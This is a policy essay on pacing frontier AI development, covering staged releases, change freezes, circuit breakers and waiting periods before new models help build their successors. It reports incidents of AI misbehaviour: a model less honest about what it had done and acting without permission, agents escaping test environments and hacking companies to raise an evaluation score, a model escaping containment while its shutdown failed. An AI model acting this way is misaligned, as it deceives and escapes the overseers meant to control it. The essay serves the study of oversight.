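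Opinions on the restriction differ. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought it necessary, given the company's claim that the industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the programme a fantastic PR move. He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic wouldn't release the details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about the last point, attackers could already have done much of what the restriction was meant to delay.

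The shortage of patches is a more awkward problem, because a head start protects only against the flaws that defenders manage to patch in that time. A rival model also limited how long this head start could last. Constantin reports that in October, about six months after the first partners got access to Mythos, Anthropic judged China's GLM-5.3 nearly as good at exploiting flaws. Amodei says that his company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

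Glasswing's fifty security-minded organisations could show what the model was able to do, but they weren't a representative sample, so they couldn't show how the public would use it. A US executive order of June 2026 has since made an even earlier stage possible. According to the Internet Governance Project, developers can volunteer to let federal agencies examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

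### A cancelled release and an open-ended pause

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both giving some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing other releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, though it had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

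The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

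OpenAI found these faults in internal testing, before any customer had the model. A small public release might have been less effective at finding them, because users will often believe an agent that falsely reports that it ran the tests, and so would rarely complain about it. The case also shows that a new model can be more capable but less trustworthy than the previous one, which is a reason to test each release afresh instead of relying on the last one's record.

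Anthropic paused later. In August it had said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the safeguards in its latest risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). Three weeks later, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches.

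Anthropic paused the release because of a weakness in its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect when somebody is trying to use a model for harm. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Some news reports treated the release pause and a separate six-week delay as the same event, but *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) makes clear that the six weeks apply to a training run.

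Amodei gave no end date for the release pause, which will last until the classifiers improve. In Leicht's terms, it is a safety gate, not a speed limit. An open-ended pause seems sensible when the missing safeguard is known, since a fixed delay could end before the classifiers are ready. But Anthropic itself decides when they are good enough, and it loses sales until then.

### Frequent small releases or fewer large ones?

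OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", releasing models early and often so that people can get used to each one before the next. If a company releases a year's progress in six steps instead of one, each step is smaller. Users face fewer surprises at once, and engineers have fewer changes to check when something breaks.

The best evidence for this view is that real use keeps revealing what tests miss, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Project Glasswing. Anthropic could have studied Mythos in private for a year without discovering how slowly other organisations would patch their software. Long gaps between releases also leave the public and lawmakers judging AI by old models.

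Critics of frequent releases reply that each one puts pressure on rivals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost around $100 billion in market value in a day. One episode can't show that releases generally cause haste, but it seems very unlikely that Google would have moved so fast without ChatGPT. A release can also help rivals directly. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that Chinese developers could make up much of the American lead by training their own models on the answers of US models, a technique called distillation. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can spread good practice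 too.

The other complaint is that testing can't keep up. If a full assessment takes a month and new models arrive every two weeks, the pace Carroll of OpenAI expected, two newer models will be out by the time the assessment is finished. Public reports also lag. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. He also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

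That is strong evidence that oversight was lagging, but it concerns testing inside a company rather than the number of public releases. The same goes for Parrack's list of OpenAI's troubles over the summer, after which the company notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and argues that a steadier pace might take little or no extra time.

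The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because small steps and time between them are both useful, and a company could have both by making less progress each year. It can't keep the same yearly progress, divide it into more releases and expect to do less testing in total. Early release to a small group has the better evidence behind it for faults like flattery, which users notice and engineers can reverse. The case is much weaker for a model that can find thousands of serious software flaws, because an attacker needs only a short time with it to do serious harm. With such a model, giving defenders a head start matters more than what the company learns from the public.

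### Where slower releases don't help

Staged release depends on being able to withdraw a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can return everyone to the old version within a day or so, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The company can't withdraw or update those copies, and users can remove the safety training with a little fine-tuning. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability six months later, the company can't go back to a more limited release.

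A developer can still release a model in stages before publishing its weights. It could first offer the model through its own service for several months and watch for harms that emerge slowly. It would also need to test versions whose safeguards experts had deliberately removed, because ordinary customers' safe use of the original is no evidence that those versions are safe. Publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, also gives some warning, but a larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lack.

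Slowing public releases doesn't by itself slow internal deployment either. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called "Model 2", meant for internal use and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, thezvi reports, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. It was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of ability, so he suspects that Anthropic specialised it for internal work. A rule about public releases wouldn't have stopped the company from using this model in research, however long customers had to wait. Strict release rules might even widen the gap between what a developer has and what outsiders can examine.

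A model can also harm people outside the company without being released to customers. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in the summer were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

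## Freezes and circuit breakers

A change freeze stops changes on dates chosen beforehand, as when a shop stops updating its website in late November. A circuit breaker stops changes when a measurement crosses a set limit, such as more than 1% of the shop's payments failing, so nobody knows in advance when or whether it will happen. Either kind of stop can cover a company's internal training and testing as well as its public releases.

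A freeze scheduled by date needs no measurement and leaves little to argue about, but it may fall in a month when nothing is wrong and end just before something goes wrong. A circuit breaker, which a measurement triggers, can stop changes at the right moment, but only if the measurement changes before the harm happens.

### How a change freeze works

Many retailers freeze their systems from shortly before Black Friday until after Christmas, when a breakdown would cost them most. They announce the dates weeks ahead and list what counts as a change, which may include new settings as well as new code. Engineers finish what they can beforehand and postpone the rest. During the freeze, the release software rejects ordinary changes while staff keep watching the live system.

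A freeze needs an exception for urgent fixes, or a newly discovered security hole could stay open for a month. Typically, an engineer explains what is broken, what would happen if the fix waited and how to undo it. A manager on call decides, a colleague checks the code, and the team tries the fix on a few machines first. A fuller review follows within days. Deciding what counts as urgent is difficult. People soon start labeling ordinary changes as emergencies if approval is easy, but making it hard delays real fixes while customers suffer. Emergency fixes also get the most hurried review, even though a second fault would do the most harm at that point.

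Every release of the Linux operating system includes a freeze. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, accepts new features for two weeks and then little except fixes for about seven more. Testers spend those weeks using a version that barely changes, which gives faults that develop slowly time to appear.

*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google's engineers, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. Even a perfect freeze would not prevent the other 30%, which have causes such as failed hardware. A freeze also only postpones changes, and they will be no safer afterwards unless people use the time to test them.

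### Google's error budgets

Google's engineers also use measured reliability to decide when to freeze changes. They choose a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests properly over four weeks. If a service receives a million requests in that time, it can fail 1,000 of them, which is its error budget. While some of the budget remains, the team can release changes under its ordinary rules. Under an example policy Google published in 2018, a team that exceeds the budget must halt all changes except the most urgent fixes and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

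Suppose a faulty release makes one request in ten fail for six hours, causing about 900 failures. If a smaller fault then adds another 200, the team exceeds its error budget, so it stops releasing new features and its programmers work on reliability instead. If nothing else goes wrong, the freeze ends once enough of the old failures are more than four weeks old. Everyone knows the restart condition from the beginning, and the chief technology officer settles any dispute about the figures.

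An error budget gives programmers a selfish reason to test carefully, since a bad release can delay their new features by weeks. But it protects only against the failures the team measures. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI's servers were responding promptly, so nearly every flattering reply would have counted as a success under an ordinary error budget.

### Do fewer changes mean fewer failures?

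The largest body of evidence on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google has owned since 2018. In most years its researchers survey thousands of people who work in software about how often their team deploys changes (puts them into live use), how long a change takes to go live, what share of deployments need an urgent repair or a rollback, and how long recovery takes. The researchers then use a clustering method to group teams with similar answers, which produced four groups in 2024.

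| Group | How often teams deploy | Deployments that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams had the lowest failure rate and the slowest had the highest, which counts against the idea that slower is safer. The pattern doesn't hold in the middle of the table, where the high group deployed more often than the medium group but had twice the failure rate. In 2025 DORA replaced these groups with seven team profiles. One of them, about 15% of teams, worked at a deliberate pace and had stable systems, so speed evidently isn't necessary for stability.

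Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who founded DORA, reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes and recovered more slowly, and their changes failed no less often. In DORA's 2019 survey, organisations with heavy formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Poor performance may partly explain the approval requirements, since companies often set up approval boards after a run of bad outages.

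All the DORA results come from volunteers estimating their own team's record, not from a random sample. Teams with good automated tests can deploy often and also catch more faults, so a team with poor tests might do worse if it only deployed more often. The surveys suggest that teams can be both fast and stable, but they don't show that speed causes stability.

DORA's more recent surveys have covered AI-written code. In 2024, a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in stability and a slight drop in the amount delivered. DORA suspected that AI was making each change bigger. In 2025, with nearly 5,000 respondents, heavier use of AI was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability.

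Freezes also tend to make changes bigger. Suppose a team finishes 8 changes a week and freezes releases for four weeks while its programmers carry on as usual. At the end, 32 changes are waiting. If the team releases them all at once and something breaks, any of the 32 could be the cause. If it releases 10 a week instead, the backlog takes sixteen weeks to clear, because 8 new changes arrive each week. A freeze works better when the people who write changes spend it on testing and repairs, as Google's policy intends.

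### Why AI models may be different

DORA's fast teams look safe largely because they recover quickly. A team that deploys four times a day makes about 1,000 deployments a year. If 5% of them fail and each failure takes an hour to fix, the team has 50 failures and about two days of impaired service. A team that deploys once a month and fails 40% of the time has only about five failures, but spends between five weeks and five months fixing them. For a shop's website, the fast team's record is clearly better. But if each failure let an agent break into another company's servers, 50 failures would be ten times as bad as five, however quickly the engineers responded.

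The surveys also count only failures that somebody noticed and had to repair, so they may miss a model that has become slightly less honest. Programmers can usually split a large feature into small changes and release them separately, whereas a newly trained model replaces the old one all at once.

The finding about approval boards seems the least likely to carry over to AI. A typical board reads a summary of a change it can't test, while an evaluator inside an AI company can run the model and look for dangers that the developer has a commercial reason to overlook. It still seems right to warn, though, that an approval step that only adds waiting time doesn't find faults.

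### Circuit breakers in stock markets

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6% in a day, and the exchanges introduced circuit breakers the following year. The present version, which dates from 2013, measures how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The short halts give people time to check the news, find cash and correct faulty orders.

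The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the scale of the pandemic. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so on three of the four it ended lower than when trading halted. It never fell as far as 13%. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though we can't know what would have happened without the halts.

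China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers. Starting on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The index hit both thresholds that day, with only about six minutes of trading between them. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

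One likely cause is what economists call the magnet effect. Traders who expect a 7% fall to halt trading have a reason to sell at 5.5%, while they still can, and their sales push the fall closer to 7%. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and Chinese shares had often swung by 5% in the previous year, so traders had good reason to expect a second halt after the first.

The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a breaker can make prices more volatile as they near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on individual shares in Taiwan and found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, with weaker evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. A group of American exchanges and trading firms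 that reviewed March 2020 found little sign of a rush to trade before a halt, though its members had helped to design and run the system. The effect probably depends on where the thresholds are set and how far apart they are.

AI companies could also rush, since a developer that expects a ban on training above some level of ability has a reason to start its next big run early. Unlike an ordinary trader, a developer can also influence the measurement. A share index comes from thousands of public trades and changes every second, but an AI company usually chooses which tests to run on its own models, and when.

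### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on models that could cause severe harm, contains a circuit breaker for AI research. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it becomes a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), "sustainably for several months". If a model reached this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

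In May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that this stop would come too late. If research runs at s times its old pace and a company needs m months to confirm the speed-up, s × m months' worth of progress at the old pace will have happened before the stop. With a fivefold speed-up and six months to confirm it, that is 30 months of progress, which the critique rounds up to about three years. The true figure could be higher, because the speed-up could pass fivefold during those six months. Anthropic had used a twofold threshold.

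The critique also objects that nobody can measure the speed-up properly. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases or say how many months "several" is. Estimates are uncertain even for a better-studied trend, the efficiency of methods for pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training). The research group Epoch AI's estimate for that trend runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. The critique suggests that such uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration. That seems a little strong, since a fivefold change is larger than the threefold range, but an estimate based on only a few months of data would be noisier than one based on years.

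A recent outside review suggests that a rough measurement is possible for someone with enough access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November 2026 it published an estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI was much of the reason. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to the assessment only in October, so the result came within weeks, which is far better than several months. The estimate doesn't settle whether OpenAI is near its own threshold, because it covers only Anthropic and OpenAI's threshold uses a 2024 baseline.

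OpenAI had no comparable outside check when it released GPT-5.5. According to the critique, outside bodies had tested the model's biological and hacking abilities, but self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

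The critique instead proposes stopping when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, with an independent body running the tests. This threshold is clearer and would probably be reached earlier, but creating enough two-month tasks and grading the results could also be slow.

### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI did stop training in 2026, for other reasons. During a test in July, its agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The news site Wallstreetcn reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (Yang Chen, in Chinese) that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. The company already had software to monitor what a model was trying to do, but didn't use it in this test because staff underestimated the model. OpenAI froze some research projects and restarted them one at a time under tighter control.

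After a warning from its own tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was pausing work because it could not rule out that Astra, a coming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Acting before a threshold has clearly been crossed is sensible when tests are imprecise, because a company that waits for proof will usually stop late.

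On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named these two developments as signs of growing risk. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman attributed the slowdown to accumulated research findings rather than one decisive event, and managers gave no estimate of how long the new safety procedures would delay work. Some of the new precautions went beyond the written framework, so the pause was partly an application of existing rules and partly a decision by people who were concerned about what they saw.

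OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring. It aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, according to Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would need about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output. Some commenters asked how anyone outside could confirm that the safeguards were ready. Others suspected that laboratories might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, which is hard to detect from outside.

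Despite the new precautions, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and reached the internet on 20 September. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, well inside the target. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

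OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company again set out to improve the security of its tests. A pause that ends before the company has fixed the underlying fault does little more than postpone the next incident. Some of these faults may appear only during training, so a longer pause in August might not have found this one.

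### Anthropic delays its next model

No incident triggered Anthropic's stop. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that the delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

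Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model is mostly a pause until a set date, with a judgement at the end. Unlike a simple freeze, it also involved reassigning staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from teams that make models more capable or run them to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in earlier months. According to The Straits Times, Amodei credited the delay with helping the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

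The number of repairs is hard to interpret. It could include thousands of trivial changes to settings and a few fixes for flaws that would have let a spy copy the weights, and it doesn't show how many problems remain. Still, the company evidently used the time to make repairs.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland and his colleagues think this is slightly too low.

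The two views are compatible because pretraining is only one part of AI research, and the rest continues. Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller experiments to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers could therefore wait several weeks longer for a particular model while AI research as a whole hardly slows. The estimate's accuracy depends on the group's model of AI progress, and it measures delay, not the value of better security. On the available evidence, the six weeks look much more useful for making repairs than for slowing AI progress.

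As with OpenAI, outsiders have difficulty telling whether the pause changed the company's plans. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this. Moving more than 100 people makes a sham less likely, but an outside evaluator who could see the original schedule would give better assurance.

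### What a usable trigger needs

To work as a circuit breaker, an AI rule needs a measure that changes early enough for stopping to help, a threshold that people agree on before they know who will cross it, someone with the authority to stop the work, and a condition for restarting it. Stock exchanges have all four. It helps that share indexes are public and that exchanges can halt trading without traders' permission.

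Finding a timely measure is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, which developers can calculate during training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one measure among several but warns that companies could game it. It suggests that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary English poorly and so look weaker than it was.

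Who should have the authority to order a pause depends mostly on who bears the loss, and when a company halts its own training, the people who decide also bear the loss. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause is warranted, if Congress gave it the power. Lifland expects contested judgements and many problems with government control, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

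A restart condition can make a stop easier to begin, because the company knows that the stop isn't permanent. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses in which one company stops training and resumes if others don't follow. Irving also disputes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that companies would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one. He argues that a conditional pause requires companies to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do. A condition about the company's own systems, such as passing a specified security test, would be easier to judge.

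The AI cases meet these requirements only in part.

| Stop | Timely measure | Threshold set in advance | Authority to stop | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's self-improvement threshold | No, it needs months of faster progress | Partly, with key terms undefined | Partly, OpenAI judges itself | Partly, OpenAI must first specify the safeguards |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly, tests gave warning but staff found the break-in a week late | Partly, for hacking ability | Yes, and OpenAI used it | Partly, new safeguards but no date for the largest run |
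| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, an alarm within 15 minutes | Partly, for the automatic shutdown | Partly, the shutdown failed but managers stopped training | Partly, better test security |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No measured trigger | No | Yes, and Anthropic used it | Partly, January if the company is satisfied |

OpenAI's written threshold is weakest on timing, which matters most for a process that speeds itself up. The pauses that have happened relied heavily on managers' judgement. The managers could therefore respond to dangers that no rule covered, but there is little assurance that they would stop again if a rival were closer or they had less money.

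The weakness that appeared in September is the easiest to fix. American exchanges regularly rehearse a market-wide halt with the firms that trade on them. An AI company could rehearse a halt by setting off a false alarm during a real training run, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the run takes to stop.

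## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next one

A new AI model can start helping to build its successor as soon as its training ends. Engineers and agents use it to write code, prepare training data, run experiments and interpret the results. If it does this better than the previous model did, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. A waiting period weakens this loop by keeping each new model out of capabilities research for a set time, while the research continues with an older model. The better the new model is at research than the older one, the more delay this causes.

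### How much AI speeds up AI research

The closest outside look at how AI models help build their successors is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

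Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The index also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

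A speed-up can have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

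More direct measurements have proved difficult. In a METR experiment, software developers submitted their own tasks and had to do some without AI. In February, METR (2026) explained why the results had become hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others couldn't easily say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent did it.

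Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. A researcher who codes eight times as fast still has to think of experiments and wait for them to finish, so total output rises by less than eightfold. Kwa calculated that total output had still more than doubled, assuming each line of code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

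Small differences in the speed-up of AI progress matter near a factor of two because Anthropic's policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk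 from them was low.

A rule that depends on telling a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2 is hard to apply when the true figure might be 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure. A waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to each new model, whatever the current speed-up is.

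### Is the loop about to run away?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the findings similarly. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a naive extrapolation assumes that each round of improvement will help the next as much as earlier rounds did, and one year of data can't establish that.

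The technologist Ramez Naam is among those who doubt that Anthropic's jump was as large as it appeared. One sceptical explanation is that the company may tune its models to the benchmarks it uses internally. METR's lower figure of 1.4 with all developers included gives this some support, though METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Another explanation is that Anthropic moved to a larger kind of model in 2026, a step it can't repeat every few months. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against the idea that bigger models explain the jump.

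AI already seems to speed up research considerably, but Amodei says it can't yet build its successor without people. A waiting period would also limit the help models already give, so the case for one doesn't depend on full automation being close.

### Amodei's proposal

In his November essay, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to filter data or make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

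He proposes to draw a line between these extremes with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up.

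Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait starts when training ends and applies to each model that advances the frontier. Reuters reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Reuters also sees the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls 14 days wholly inadequate and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too.

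### Which models and which uses?

A company trains a model over weeks or months and saves many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so "new model" and "after training" both need definitions. Amodei's wording leaves both open to argument. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a more exact rule. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of a checkpoint. From then until the waiting period ends, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

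| Rule | Length of wait | Models covered | What the developer may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Each one that advances the frontier | Use the model for research on making future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable |
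| annawang's rule | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Those substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, above a minimum level | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing |

Under Anthropic's rule, an engineer could use a new model on the first day to fix the payroll system but not to design a better training method. Many jobs fall between the two. For example, using the model to repair the software that schedules work on the company's chips may make every training run a little faster. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

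Barring nearly all internal use, as annawang suggests, is simpler to check because an auditor needs to know only whether the model ran outside safety testing, not what each job was for. But it disrupts more work, since staff who have nothing to do with research must wait too. Either rule requires reliable records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that without them, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

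annawang's rule would let a developer continue training a checkpoint during its wait. Stopping that training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It could also let better methods pile up unused, which might make the next step larger.

### A worked example

Suppose a company takes six months to build Model 1 with its existing AI. With the help of Model 1, it can build Model 2 in four months, a third less time. Model 2 cuts the next build by another third, to 2.67 months. Without a waiting period, the company finishes Model 3 12.67 months after starting Model 1.

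Now suppose each model must wait three months before it can help build the next one, and the company uses the previous model in the meantime. Suppose also that the speed of each build depends only on which model is helping.

1. Model 1 still takes six months.
2. Work on Model 2 begins with the old AI, which would need six months for the whole job. In three months, the company gets half of it done. Model 1 then takes over and would need four months for the whole job, so the remaining half takes two. The total is five months.
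3. Work on Model 3 begins with Model 1, which gets three quarters of it done in three months. Model 2 finishes the last quarter in 0.67 months. The total is 3.67 months.

The company finishes Model 3 after 14.67 months, two months later than without the rule. It has waited six months in all, but each three-month wait delayed the work by only one month, because the older model kept working at two thirds of the newer one's speed. As long as the wait is shorter than the build, the delay is a third of the wait. A 14-day wait would delay each model by less than five days.

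A waiting period causes a longer delay when each new model does more to speed up work on the next one, which is a good property for a safety measure. If each model halved the time needed to build the next one, for example, a three-month wait would delay the next model by a month and a half.

The example also contains a stranger result. Without a wait, the build times shrink so fast that they add up to only 18 months, however many models the company builds:

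6 + 4 + 2.67 + 1.78 + … = 6 / (1 − 2/3) = 18

Taken literally, the company would build infinitely many models in a year and a half. With the three-month wait, it would have finished four.

### Why a delay prevents infinite growth

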